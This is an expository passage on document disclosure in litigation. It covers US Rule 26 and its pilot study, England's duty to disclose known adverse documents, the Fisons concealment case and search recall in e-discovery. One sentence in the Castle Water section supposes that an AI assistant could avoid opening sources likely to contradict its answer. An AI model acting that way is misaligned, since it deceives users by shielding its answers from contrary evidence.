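The phrase "may use to support" excludes harmful documents because it depends on what the disclosing party plans to use. The oven manufacturer will never use the engineer's email to show that its valve was safe, so the duty doesn't cover the email, however important it is. A document that partly hurts and partly helps a party must be disclosed only if the party might rely on it.

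The new duty mostly requires what a party would do anyway out of self-interest. In the disclosure models, a party with strong evidence reveals it voluntarily, and the problem is that a party whose evidence falls below the cutoff withholds it. The 2000 rule makes the first party reveal its evidence sooner, which helps its opponent prepare, but it does not require the second to reveal its evidence. The automatic penalty does at least fit the duty now, because a ban on using undisclosed evidence hurts a party that had planned to use it.

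The same package also limited parties to seeking material relevant to a claim or defense, unless the judge allowed more. Before, they could seek anything relevant to the subject matter of the lawsuit. So opponents, who now had to request harmful documents, could request somewhat less than before.

### Arizona's rule and the second attempt

Arizona's state courts adopted a broader disclosure duty than the federal courts and kept it. Since 1992, the state's Rule 26.1 has required parties to disclose relevant information early in a case, including information that hurts them. A party that knowingly fails to disclose damaging information can face serious sanctions, up to the loss of a claim or defense.

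In June 2016 the federal rulemakers approved a trial of a similar duty, the Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot, modeled partly on Arizona's practice and partly on Canada's. According to a manual for the pilot in Arizona's federal court, lawyers and clients in places with such duties complied "faithfully, at first because of the consequences" and later because the culture had changed. The Federal Judicial Center also published an hour-long discussion in which judges and lawyers from Arizona's state courts described their experience. That experience was a good reason to run the pilot but weak evidence of compliance, because lawyers and judges don't see what a party has successfully concealed.

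Judges in the District of Arizona and the Northern District of Illinois, which includes Chicago, volunteered for the pilot. It began in Arizona in May 2017 and in Illinois in June 2017, and took in new cases for three years. Each court issued a standing order with discovery requests that the parties had to answer, whether or not the information helped them. The answers were due 30 days after the first responsive pleading, normally the defendant's answer to the complaint. Parties could still send their own requests afterwards, an arrangement one judge compared to wearing a belt and suspenders.

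This design partly addresses Scalia's objection. The manufacturer's lawyer would be responding to a court's written request, an ordinary part of the job, rather than volunteering the email entirely on his own initiative. But he would still have to decide what was relevant to the bakery's case.

Emery Lee and Jason Cantone of the FJC studied the pilot through court records, surveys of lawyers in closed cases, and interviews with judges and court staff. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules reprinted their October 2022 report. The report's main counts and two of its survey results are below.

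| Result | Arizona | Northern Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot cases filed | 5,078 | 12,133 |
| Cases where at least one party answered the court's requests, from a sample of court records | 65% | 44% |
| The same figure, from the survey of lawyers | about 65% | 55% |
| Participating cases where the parties' planning report raised a dispute over the pilot | 7% | 3% |
| Participating cases with a motion to compel an answer | under 1% | 3% |
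| Plaintiffs' lawyers who said the pilot revealed information that nobody would probably have requested | 24% | 19% |
| Defense lawyers who said the same | 18% | 12% |

Participation was far from complete, particularly in Illinois. Some cases probably ended before the answers were due, and some parties may have exchanged answers without recording them with the court. Arizona lawyers rated the pilot more favorably in the survey. Their federal court had applied the 1993 duty, and many of them also knew the state's rule, whereas the Northern District of Illinois had applied the duty only when a judge ordered it. This suggests that familiarity helps, although the ratings could also reflect differences in the cases. The deadline seems to have been manageable. Where court records showed when a party answered, the median time was 32 days, just over the 30 allowed.

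### Did the pilot make cases shorter?

Lee and Cantone compared pilot cases with other cases filed between January 1, 2014 and March 12, 2020, the day before the United States declared a national emergency over the coronavirus. For comparison, they included cases from two districts outside the pilot, the Southern District of New York for Northern Illinois and the Eastern District of California for Arizona. Some cases were still open at the time of the analysis, and leaving them out would have biased the result by removing the slowest cases.

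They therefore used a Cox regression, a method for studying how long things last when some haven't ended yet. For the cases still open at each point after filing, it estimates how the chance of closing next depends on characteristics such as case type, district and whether the case was in the pilot. An unfinished case counts as open up to the last date the researchers observed it, so they don't have to guess when it will end.

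Pilot cases closed at a rate 33% higher than similar cases outside the pilot. If 30 of every 1,000 open similar cases closed in a given month, about 40 of every 1,000 open pilot cases would close. If the closing rate stayed constant throughout a case, the higher rate would shorten the typical case by about a quarter rather than 33%, for example from twelve months to nine.

The estimate depends heavily on controlling for the pandemic. When the researchers left that control out of the regression, the result reversed and the pilot appeared to make cases longer. Including it makes sense because pilot cases all began in 2017 or later, so many were still open when the pandemic disrupted the courts, whereas most cases from 2014 or 2015 had already closed. Without the control, pandemic delays would be counted as effects of the pilot. Still, a result that changes direction with one control is less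 secure than one that holds across several reasonable analyses.

Another difficulty is that the judges volunteered for the pilot, and judges who like early disclosure may also manage their cases more actively and close them faster. The regression accounted for differences between districts and types of case, but a difference between two judges in the same courthouse could still look like an effect of the pilot. Randomly assigning some of each judge's cases to the pilot would have dealt with this.

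The pilot also changed when defendants had to answer a complaint. Normally, a defendant who asks the judge to dismiss a case can wait to answer until the judge rules. Pilot defendants had to answer anyway, so the case could move forward in the meantime. This might have shortened many cases even if no party had revealed a harmful document. The time savings are probably real, but they are poor evidence that the duty made parties more candid.

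### What the lawyers reported

About a third of the lawyers whom the FJC contacted responded to the survey. They rated the pilot best for providing relevant information earlier, and many more called it fair than unfair. Plaintiffs' lawyers were generally more positive than defense lawyers. When asked whether the pilot had reduced discovery costs and total costs for their own clients, lawyers tended to give neutral or negative answers. They also didn't generally think that it had focused discovery on the important issues or helped the parties settle. The researchers concluded that, if the pilot did shorten cases, neither side's lawyers were "particularly enthusiastic about it". Nobody surveyed the clients, who pay the costs and might have cared more than their lawyers about the months saved.

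Between 12% and 24% of lawyers, depending on the district and the side, agreed that the pilot had revealed information that nobody would otherwise have requested. Their answers come closest to showing what a duty to volunteer can add to a right to demand. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules read the result as negative, but the duty doesn't need to matter in most cases to be worth having. Most cases may contain no document that requests would miss, so if the duty exposes such a document in even one case in eight, that is a considerable gain.

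The figures can't show that it did. Lawyers were judging their own cases from memory and had to guess what someone would have requested without the pilot. The question also covered any information, so a lawyer could agree because the other side had volunteered an extra witness who helped its own case. And it missed an important benefit, the disclosure of documents that a lawyer would have requested but not received. Suppose the bakery's lawyer would have asked for emails about the valve, but the manufacturer would have read his request narrowly and produced nothing. If the pilot brought out the engineer's email, the lawyer should still answer "no", because he would have requested it.

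At least one judge thought the pilot helped with this second problem, telling the FJC that it "eliminates the game playing of rule 34 requests parsed by the producing party". A broad standing request leaves less room to argue that an awkward document falls just outside the wording. But the judge could only have known about game playing that was detected.

The low number of motions to compel is hard to interpret for the same reason. It is good evidence against Scalia's prediction of constant disputes, since even in Illinois only 3% of participating cases had such a motion, but it doesn't show that parties disclosed everything. A party files a motion to compel when it has grounds to think that something is missing, so complete disclosure and successful concealment both result in no motion. To tell them apart, researchers would have needed to search a sample of parties' files independently and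 compare the results with what the parties had disclosed. Confidentiality and cost would make that difficult, and neither the FJC nor RAND attempted it.

### After the 2022 report

The pilot has not led the rulemakers to restore the duty. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' March 2023 agenda listed the FJC's report as an update rather than an action item, and the discovery proposal up for action concerned privilege logs. In the 2026 reprint of the rules, Rule 26(a)(1) still covers only what a party may use to support its own case. The oven manufacturer can therefore wait for the bakery to ask for the engineer's email, whereas in many English business disputes it would have to disclose an adverse document it knew about.

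## The English duty to disclose known adverse documents

In England's main business courts, a party must disclose any document that it knows to be harmful to its own case, unless the document is privileged. The duty applies even if the opponent never asks and the judge orders no other disclosure. It began in a pilot in January 2019 and, unlike the duty in the American pilot, became permanent in October 2022. English lawyers mostly want to keep the duty, although they dislike the expensive procedure around it and hardly ever rely on the duty alone. (They call the whole document process "disclosure", where Americans say "discovery".)

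### From the train of inquiry to a duty to volunteer

English courts once required parties to disclose far more. In *Compagnie Financiere du Pacifique v Peruvian Guano Co* (1882), Lord Justice Brett held that a party must disclose any document that could reasonably be expected to contain information that might, but need not, help the opponent's case or damage its own, directly or indirectly. Lawyers call this the train-of-inquiry test, because it covers documents that prove nothing themselves but could lead to others that do. In the oven case, the manufacturer would have had to disclose a laboratory rota showing only which engineer had worked on the valve, since the rota could lead the bakery to him. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2011) said the train-of-inquiry test was still the general test in Australia's High Court.

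The test helped parties who didn't yet know what to look for, but it was costly. Lord Woolf, a senior judge, objected to the time and money that lawyers spent on documents hardly anyone used at trial, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors. His review in the 1990s led to England's present Civil Procedure Rules, and Part 31 of those rules abolished the test in April 1999. Under its "standard disclosure", a party had to make a reasonable search and disclose the documents it relied on, as well as those that harmed its own case or that harmed or supported another party's. A party would no longer have had to disclose the rota, but would still have had to disclose the engineer's email.

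Woolf had first proposed a narrower test, which, according to another Law Gazette article, covered only harmful documents of which a party "is aware". The duty introduced in 2019 revived that idea.

By then the volume of electronic records had made Part 31 expensive too. In the lecture *Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts*, Flaux (2023), the judge who led the reform, recalled that senior company lawyers complained to the heads of the judiciary in 2016. The working group that followed concluded that disclosure lacked structure and that lawyers often failed to cooperate over it. One of its members later described an investigation with 40 million reviewable documents.

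The group's new rules are now the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*. They cover most cases in the Business and Property Courts, which are specialist courts in London and seven other cities for commercial, property, construction, insolvency and similar disputes. The County Court, which hears most smaller civil claims, does not use them.

### What counts as adverse and known

Suppose the bakery had sued the oven manufacturer in the Business and Property Courts in Leeds. Under Practice Direction 57AD, a document is adverse if it, or any information in it, "contradicts or materially damages" the disclosing party's claims or version of events on a disputed issue, or supports an opponent's. The issue doesn't have to be on the list the parties draw up to guide their searches, so the manufacturer can't avoid the duty by keeping the valve off that list.

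An adverse document is "known" if the party is "actually aware", without searching further than it already has, both that it has or once had control of the document and that the document is adverse. Someone who remembers a test result but doesn't realize that it hurts the company meets only the first condition.

A company is aware of a document if anyone in it with "accountability or responsibility" for the events in dispute, or for running the lawsuit, is aware of it. The manager who received the engineer's warning would surely count, and the engineer probably would too. A help-desk worker who once took a call about a sticking valve might not. The company must also take reasonable steps to check with people who held such responsibility and have since left, so it doesn't stop being aware of the email just because the engineer has retired.

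If a party knows of an adverse document but can't find it, it meets the duty by disclosing that fact, although the court may order more. The definition also includes documents that a party used to have, so if the manufacturer's server has wiped the email but the engineer remembers it, the manufacturer must reveal that it existed. In the disclosure model described earlier, deletion protected a party by making it less likely that anyone would learn of the evidence. The English rule reduces that protection if somebody remembers the document and admits that it existed.

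### Castle Water and the duty to check

In *Castle Water v Thames Water Utilities* (2020), the High Court rejected a literal reading of the actual-awareness test, under which a company could benefit from asking its staff nothing. Castle Water had bought Thames Water's non-household business in 2017. Ashby writes in *Continuing Obligation To Disclose Adverse Documents* that Castle Water found much of the information it received about customers, debts and performance to be wrong or incomplete. It sued, and the two companies disagreed about what each had to do to find known adverse documents.

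Mr Justice Stuart-Smith held that a party must take reasonable steps to check whether it has any known adverse documents. *The disclosure pilot and adverse documents* (Fennell, 2020) explains that, for an organization of any size or a case of any complexity, asking staff a general question is not enough. Asking only the people at the top is also not enough, unless the issue concerns nobody else. Once a party learns from its checks that an adverse document exists, it must make reasonable and proportionate efforts to locate it. The judge thought any weaker reading would turn the disclosure pilot into a "rogue's charter".

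The oven manufacturer would therefore have to do more than ask its directors whether they knew of anything harmful. It should also ask the people who designed, tested and serviced the valve whether they had ever seen or heard of one sticking when hot. Greenwood and Hazlett (2020), in *Disclosure*, advise companies to keep a full record of such checks in case someone challenges them. A company doesn't have to check continually, but it must check again if the dispute changes. If the bakery later added a claim about the oven's thermostat, a previously harmless report could become adverse.

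The judge saw a "clear distinction" between checks, which the duty requires, and searches, which it doesn't. Fennell doubted that the distinction was clear, and Ashby's own summary of the ruling calls the required steps searches. Roughly, a check seems to mean questioning people, and a search seems to mean going through files. If so, the duty doesn't cover an email that everyone has forgotten.

The distinction also allows deliberate ignorance. Any adverse document a party finds becomes known, even if the search was voluntary, so a company that suspects its files are damaging has a reason not to open them. An AI assistant could similarly avoid opening sources likely to contradict its answer.

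### The procedure around the duty

Practice Direction 57AD also requires several other steps. First, a party must preserve documents once it knows that it may become involved in a lawsuit. The manufacturer must suspend automatic deletion and take reasonable steps to stop outside companies from destroying records they hold for it. It must also write to current and former employees who may have relevant documents that it lacks. Its lawyers must obtain written confirmation that it has taken these steps, and each side must confirm in writing, when it serves its claim or defense, that it has taken steps to preserve documents.

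Each side normally gives initial disclosure along with that claim or defense. It provides the key documents it has relied on and those the opponent needs to understand its case. It need not conduct a new search or include anything adverse. The parties can agree to skip initial disclosure, and it is not required if a party states in good faith that it would exceed about 1,000 pages or 200 documents, whichever is larger.

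A party that wants more must ask for extended disclosure, which the court must approve. If either side expects to request a search, the claimant drafts a list of "issues for disclosure", the key disputes that the court will need documents to resolve. The draft is due within 42 days of the last formal statement of either side's case, and the other side has 21 days to respond. The parties put the list into a joint form, the Disclosure Review Document, which also describes where each side keeps its data and what the searches might cost. For each issue, they propose one of five models, and the judge decides any disagreement, usually at the first case management conference.

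| Model | What a party discloses besides known adverse documents | Search required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | None |
| B | Key documents it relied on, and those the opponent needs to understand its case | None beyond what it has already done |
| C | Particular documents or narrow classes, usually ones the opponent has requested | As the court directs |
| D | Documents likely to help or harm any party's case on the issue | Reasonable and proportionate |
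| E | The same, plus documents that may start a train of inquiry | Usually wider than D, and only in exceptional cases |

Model E keeps the 1882 test for rare cases. Under every model, a party must still disclose known adverse documents, normally by the date the court sets for extended disclosure. If the court orders no extended disclosure, the party has 60 days from the first case management conference.

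### Certificates, contempt and the lawyer's role

The party then signs the Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Certificate*, which states that, to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief, the party has disclosed the unprivileged adverse documents it knows about. If the party is a company, everyone responsible for the events or the lawsuit must first confirm to the signer that they have handed over all the adverse documents they know about. By contrast, an American lawyer who signs a response to a request doesn't certify that the response is complete.

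Anyone who signs a false certificate, or causes someone else to sign one, without honestly believing it is true risks proceedings for contempt of court, which can end in prison. If a manager deceives an honest signer, the manager might face these proceedings but the signer would not. The court can also postpone a hearing, attach conditions to further disclosure or order a party to pay costs.

These threats make concealment harder because several people may have to lie or keep quiet, each at personal risk. But the bakery's lawyer is not present when the manufacturer questions its staff. In the American version of the story, the lawyer learned of the email by questioning the engineer under oath before trial. English procedure has no routine equivalent, so the manufacturer may be the only one who questions the engineer, unless it calls him as a witness.

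The lawyers owe separate duties to the court. They must take reasonable steps to preserve documents they hold, advise and help the client to comply, cooperate with the other side's lawyers, act honestly, and review any claim of privilege. Fennell describes stricter duties that solicitors, the lawyers who run a case day to day, already had under Part 31. A solicitor should take possession of the original documents early, decide what is relevant instead of leaving that to the client, and investigate if there are reasonable grounds to suspect the client has withheld something. If disclosure proves incomplete and the client refuses to correct it, the solicitor must withdraw.

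A solicitor may well refuse to help hide the email, because doing so would risk their career. But the bakery wouldn't learn what was missing if the solicitor withdrew, and the solicitor can't refuse without knowing about the email. Fennell thought that clients could apparently carry out the *Castle Water* checks without a solicitor's overall supervision. This would remove a safeguard from the step the duty depends on.

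Privilege leaves another gap, because the duty excludes privileged documents and a party may normally describe them as a class instead of listing each one. If the manufacturer treats the email as privileged because the engineer copied it to the legal department, the bakery may never learn that the email exists. The main protection is then the duty of the manufacturer's lawyer to review the privilege claim.

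### What the pilot's users reported

Rachael Mulheron, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, monitored the pilot and published three interim reports. For the third, she sent practitioners a questionnaire in October 2019. She received 71 responses, totaling more than 750 pages, according to the university's *Disclosure Pilot in the Business and Property Courts*. Most were unfavorable. HSF Kramer's *Judicial update on operation of the disclosure pilot scheme* (2020) reports that 85% of respondents said the pilot had not saved costs overall, and 4% said it had. Only 6% saw the change of culture that the judges had wanted. Forty-two percent thought disclosure had become less accurate, 16% thought it had become more accurate, and the rest couldn't say.

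The joint form and the list of issues drew the strongest complaints. The Law Gazette reported a case with 35 groups of defendants and 103 issues, where keeping the spreadsheet up to date was a full-time job for two junior lawyers. Mulheron warned that several people had responded because they had "beefs" with the scheme, and that it was too early to judge its effect on total costs.

Hausfeld's *Disclosure pilot scheme a further step in the right direction* reports that 44% of respondents had problems with the duty to volunteer adverse documents, including its deadline, the meaning of "adverse" and when a party "knows" of a document. The rulemakers later clarified the deadline.

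Enforcement seems to have been light. The Association of Costs Lawyers noted that respondents reported only three cases where a court had penalized a party in costs over disclosure, and some said judges had no interest in investigating how the parties had behaved. If that is typical, the threat of contempt may deter individuals who sign certificates, but companies have less reason to worry about the milder penalties.

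### The 2026 survey and the planned reform

A larger survey ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and received 215 responses from solicitors, barristers, judges and disclosure companies. The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) reported that 19% considered the reforms a success and 64% did not. Two-thirds said disclosure now took up a larger share of a case's costs. When asked about a recent disclosure exercise, 54% thought it would have cost less under Part 31 and 7% thought more. In 20 examples, the cost per disclosed document ranged from £4 to £333.

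Much of this money goes on deciding what to look for. *Henshaw J Talk to Leeds Business & Property Courts Forum* (Henshaw, 2026), an unofficial summary by a High Court judge, cites cases in which the list of issues alone took 25 to 40 hours of a senior solicitor's time. Some respondents said they now advise certain clients not to sue because of the early expense. Others said opponents worded the issues to exclude potentially adverse documents. A party must still disclose adverse documents it already knows about, even if the wording of the issues keeps them out of a search.

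Henshaw cautioned that the respondents were self-selected and might lean toward people with strong, often negative, views. Some other assessments are more favourable. Mills & Reeve's *The new face of disclosure* (2025) cites judicial commentary that applications for specific documents after the first case management conference have fallen dramatically. In the survey, however, 47% saw more contested disclosure applications than under Part 31 and only 9% saw fewer. Both could be true if parties now argue about disclosure earlier. The article also covers two 2025 rulings, which concerned costs and procedure more than adverse documents. In *BDW v Ardmore*, the court let a claimant increase its disclosure budget, and in *Voltaire v Watson*, the court discouraged parties from turning informal guidance hearings into full contests.

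Respondents generally regarded the duty as an important safeguard, and a majority considered it a helpful reform, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Disclosure Review Working Group considering simplification of Practice Direction 57AD*. Neither survey counted how many adverse documents parties had disclosed because of the duty.

Lawyers value their opponents' duty to volunteer evidence, but how they use the models is probably better evidence of how far they trust it. Model A, which relies on the duty alone, is hardly used, and Model D, which adds a search, is the most common. Habit may partly explain this, and mistrust may explain more. Flaux thought that parties drew up overlong lists of issues partly because they didn't trust the other side to comply and feared letting it hide "what is probably a mythical 'smoking gun'". The same worries could lead them to ask for a search.

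The working group plans to simplify the rules but has ruled out a simple return to Part 31. In July 2026 it hoped to consult on proposals later that year or in early 2027. A popular suggestion among respondents was to replace the list of issues with a table of targeted requests, like those used in international arbitration, in which each side explains what it wants and the other gives its objections. Many also favored keeping the duty to disclose known adverse documents as a separate obligation. The duty would complement the requests, since the bakery's lawyer can't write a targeted request for an email he doesn't know exists.

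## Why requests miss documents the requester has never seen

A party requesting documents has to describe papers it has never seen, and the opponent who holds them decides what the description covers. The bakery's lawyer might ask for reports of the valve "failing" when the engineer wrote that it "sticks". The manufacturer could deliberately read the request narrowly, or search honestly and still miss most of the relevant documents. Software has made honest searches much better since the 1980s, but it does little to prevent deliberately narrow readings.

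### A warning letter in another product's file

In January 1986, two-year-old Jennifer Pollock had seizures that left her with permanent brain damage. Her blood contained too much theophylline, the main ingredient of the asthma medicine Somophyllin Oral Liquid. Her parents sued her pediatrician, James Klicpera, and the manufacturer, Fisons. Klicpera brought his own claim against Fisons for failing to warn him of the danger. The dispute over documents reached Washington's highest court, and Chief Justice Andersen (1993) set out the requests and answers in detail in *Washington State Physicians Insurance Exchange & Ass'n v. Fisons Corp*.

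In November 1986, Klicpera's lawyer asked for "any letters sent by your company to physicians concerning theophylline toxicity in children". Fisons had sent such a letter in June 1981. According to Taylor's *Sleazy In Seattle*, it went to 2,000 selected doctors and warned of life-threatening toxicity in children who took theophylline and then caught a virus. Fisons replied that it would produce "such letters, if any, regarding Somophyllin Oral Liquid". But the 1981 letter promoted a rival Fisons drug, Intal, and the company kept it in Intal's files. Fisons later argued that its reply had limited the search to Somophyllin's files, but it hadn't said so at the time.

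Other requests failed in similar ways. Klicpera asked for seminar materials on theophylline, and Fisons said it had none. The Pollocks' lawyer asked for any "Dear Doctor" warning letters about Somophyllin, and Fisons promised to produce what it had. The 1981 letter began "Dear Doctor", but Fisons's lawyers later argued that the phrase meant only letters mailed to every US physician at the request of the Food and Drug Administration.

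One request would have turned up the letter, because it asked for everything in several departments' files on Intal. Fisons objected that this came to millions of pages, about 85% of those departments' documents, on a drug that was not at issue. The objection was reasonable on its own, but it was misleading because Fisons had also told the court that the Somophyllin file held all or nearly all the documents that mattered.

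Klicpera settled with the Pollocks in January 1989. In March 1990, about a month before the scheduled trial, an anonymous source sent the letter to the lawyers on the other side. The official supervising discovery then ordered Fisons to hand over its theophylline documents, and about 10,000 arrived the next day. They included a 1985 memo in which a Fisons manager described an "epidemic" of theophylline toxicity. Fisons settled with the Pollocks the following month for $6.9 million.

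The trial judge still refused to penalize Fisons or its lawyers, partly because they had done what local lawyers customarily did and partly because nobody had filed a motion to compel. The state supreme court reversed. It held that the duty to certify discovery responses, which Washington had copied from federal Rule 26(g), does not depend on bad intent, local custom or a prior motion to compel. A warning about Somophyllin's main ingredient is a document about Somophyllin, wherever the company files it. A party that objects to part of a request has to say so specifically, but Fisons had objected in general terms and then promised to produce the documents.

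Fisons also argued that its opponents should have asked more precisely. Andersen replied that, given how Fisons was answering, no conceivable request would have uncovered the documents unless the doctor had somehow known to ask for the letter of June 30, 1981.

The supreme court sent the case back for the trial judge to set a penalty. In January 1994, Taylor reported, Fisons and its law firm, Bogle & Gates, agreed to pay $325,000, and the law firm admitted it had broken the rules. One of the firm's partners acknowledged he had known about the letter since March 1987 and had advised Fisons not to disclose it. Fourteen experts, including a well-known professor of legal ethics, had sworn that the firm's conduct was proper, and most suggested it was normal.

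The penalty was about 5% of what Fisons paid the Pollocks. In the earlier model of disclosure, a penalty that small relative to the amount in dispute deters all concealment only if searches succeed more than nine times in ten. More than three years of requests had failed to produce the letter. Taylor estimated that Fisons's total bill exceeded $10 million. Lawyers close to the case thought Fisons could once have settled the dispute for $1.5 million. Concealment therefore lost Fisons money, but only because somebody leaked the letter.

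Under today's federal Rule 34, Fisons would have had to disclose that it was withholding documents because of its objections, or lie. But the rule doesn't stop a party from deciding that a document falls outside the request, which was one of Fisons's arguments.

### Lawyers who found a fifth of the documents

Unlike Fisons's lawyers, who had the letter and chose to withhold it, the two lawyers studied in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) wanted to find the documents. They were defending a company in a large lawsuit, and their database held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. They wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into word searches on IBM's STAIRS system and revised them until the requesting lawyer was satisfied that the search had found at least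 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then measured recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of found documents that are relevant. Average recall was 20% and average precision was 79%. The table applies those averages to a hypothetical request with 500 relevant documents in a database of 40,000.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
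| Search finds it | 100 | 27 | 127 |
| Search misses it | 400 | 39,473 | 39,873 |
| Total | 500 | 39,500 | 40,000 |

Recall is 100 out of 500, and precision is 100 out of 127. The lawyers saw only the documents in the top row, and nearly four in five of those were useful, so they had little reason to suspect that the row below held another 400 useful ones.

To estimate what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the remaining database that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. They mixed these samples with the search results, so the lawyers judging relevance didn't know which documents the searches had found. Sampling the whole database would have been impractical, because for most requests fewer than 2% of its documents were relevant. Since they didn't count relevant documents outside the parts they sampled, true recall was probably lower than the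 estimated 20%.

The searches failed because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but the documents also called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". Critics of the people involved tended to write "accident", while those who might have been to blame preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". Minutes of one meeting opened with someone remarking that they all knew why they were there. This is a particular problem for a party looking for adverse documents, because the people with most to hide may use the hardest words to guess. For another topic, the paralegals searched on three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 others that turned up more relevant documents. The researchers followed one device through five different names in a week of searching and stopped only because they ran out of time.

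Large databases make this worse. When a single word brings up thousands of documents, the searcher adds more words to get a manageable list, and each added word excludes some relevant documents. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of a given word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. One word then finds 49% of the relevant documents. If the chances are independent, a search that requires five such words finds 0.49⁵, or under 3%. Blair and Maron often saw searches with four or five required terms. The real drop would usually be smaller because related words tend to appear together.

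These lawyers were searching their own side's documents, could refine a search as often as they liked, and worked with a paralegal who had helped set up the database. The bakery's lawyer has none of those advantages when he drafts a request. If the manufacturer just searches for the words he used, it may honestly report that it found nothing.

### What software finds now

Lawyers no longer have to rely on guessing search terms. Starting in 2006, the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government project, tested search methods on mock discovery requests. In active learning, a common method, a person marks some documents as relevant or not, the software ranks the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones, and the ranking improves as the person marks more. CloudNine, a discovery software company, quotes TREC's conclusion that several teams between 2008 and 2011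 achieved recall (the share of relevant documents found) about as high as anyone could reasonably measure, while people read only a fraction of the collection.

A 2011 article by Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, compared five of these machine-assisted reviews with human review of the same TREC requests. The machine-assisted reviews averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, against 59% and 32% for the human reviewers. The difference in recall was not statistically significant, so the stronger result was that the software found about as much of the relevant material as people did and returned far less irrelevant material. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, quotes a 2012 opinion, *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, which cited their article and described the goal as better recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

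The latest systems use language models, which apply written instructions to each document. In *Results Are In*, Keeling describes a 2026 test by his law firm, Redgrave, on about 45,000 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. A document counted as relevant only if it related to a drug company's compliance with federal rules, so mentioning opioids was not enough. Redgrave compared Relativity's language-model tool with a 24-person team using Relativity's active-learning software, and measured both against an expert's judgment of a random sample.

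| | Language model | Human team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Relevant share of the discarded documents | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and argued that the recall figures were not comparable, because the human team could reject anything the older software suggested but nobody filtered the language model's choices. With the human team's decisions applied to both, recall was 60% for the language model and 64% for the older software. Without them, it was 88% and 97%. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the older software had suggested about three-quarters of the collection. A better comparison for the language model is Cormack and Grossman's own active-learning method, which learned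 from 2,000 of the human team's decisions and performed roughly as well.

Most of the relevant documents that the human team missed were ones it had read and rejected. The expert marked 73 documents in the sample as relevant. The percentages imply that the older software put about 71 of these in front of the team, which rejected about 24. Some of those rejections were probably mistakes and others reasonable disagreements, since the expert also rejected 61% of the documents that the team had accepted. The expert's standard was not fixed either. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert changed ten of his decisions to "relevant" after reading the model's explanations, and nobody tested whether an explanation could also have led him to change a correct decision.

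The Redgrave test covered only one case and one set of instructions, but other reviews have reported even higher recall. In March 2025, Syllo, which sells a system of AI agents for this work, announced an average estimated recall of 97.8% over ten reviews. But Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) found no legal authority declaring it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents a request covers.

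A system that finds 88% of the documents on a difficult legal question could presumably recognize an "unfortunate situation" as an accident, so guessing the right words is now a much smaller problem. But the party holding the documents still chooses which files to load and writes the instructions. If Fisons had used a language model, its lawyers could have left out Intal's files and told the model to find documents about Somophyllin Oral Liquid. The model might then have missed the letter even if it had performed perfectly.

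### Looking behind the answer

A requester can avoid some of these problems by asking how the other side keeps its records before asking for their contents. In a deposition, the bakery's lawyer can ask where complaints about valves go, who reads them and what the engineers call the fault. Fisons's manager of medical communications kept a thorough collection of material on theophylline's dangers, and asking who tracked such reports might have led to him. But Fisons answered written questions evasively and avoided naming him as someone who knew about the subject. When the bakery questions the company as a witness, the company chooses and prepares the person who answers.

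Subpoenas to outsiders don't depend on how the opponent interprets a request. About 2,000 doctors had received the 1981 letter, and any of them might have kept a copy. But Klicpera was not among them, and his lawyer would have needed a reason to ask other doctors. The 1985 memo was internal, so a subpoena to outsiders would probably not have found it.

The two sides can also negotiate search terms. This works best when the holder reports how many documents each term finds and both sides read a sample of the results, since a requester can't know in advance that engineers call a burned-out circuit "fried". An untested list may leave the requester worse off, because the holder can later defend a poor search by pointing out that the requester agreed to the terms.

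Another check is to sample the documents that the search discarded, but the search may have missed many relevant documents even if they make up a small percentage of the discarded pile. In the table of 40,000 documents, only 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, although the search missed 80% of the relevant ones. The human team in the Redgrave test discarded a pile that was only 3% relevant and still missed 36% of the relevant documents. Anyone using this check therefore has to estimate the number of relevant documents in the discarded pile and compare it with the number the search found.

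The sample also has to cover everything that people or software rejected. Cameron reports that the human team's standard check put its recall at 100%, when the random sample showed 64%. If a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the software learned from the rejection as if it were correct, and the check could not detect the mistake. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes another bias that arises when the people checking a sample know that someone has already judged every document in it irrelevant. Blair and Maron avoided this in 1985 by hiding where each document came from.

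Finally, a requester can seek discovery about the search itself, including which custodians' files the holder searched, what it left out and what instructions it gave the software. This addresses the Fisons problem most directly, because an instruction limited to one product's files would show that the holder had read the request narrowly. Judges are often reluctant to allow this discovery without some sign that the search failed, such as the missing chats that plaintiffs noticed in the Google antitrust cases. Lawyers may also argue that their instructions to a language model reveal their legal thinking, which *Hickman* protects. Cormack and Grossman note that Redgrave has kept its instructions confidential, even though it shared the rest of its data with them.

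### Needing facts to get facts

A plaintiff can use these tools only if the lawsuit reaches discovery. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete. The customers could show that the companies had stayed out of each other's territories, but not that they had agreed to. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and that this one did not, because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. The majority worried that the cost of discovery would push defendants to settle weak claims, and doubted that judges could control that cost.

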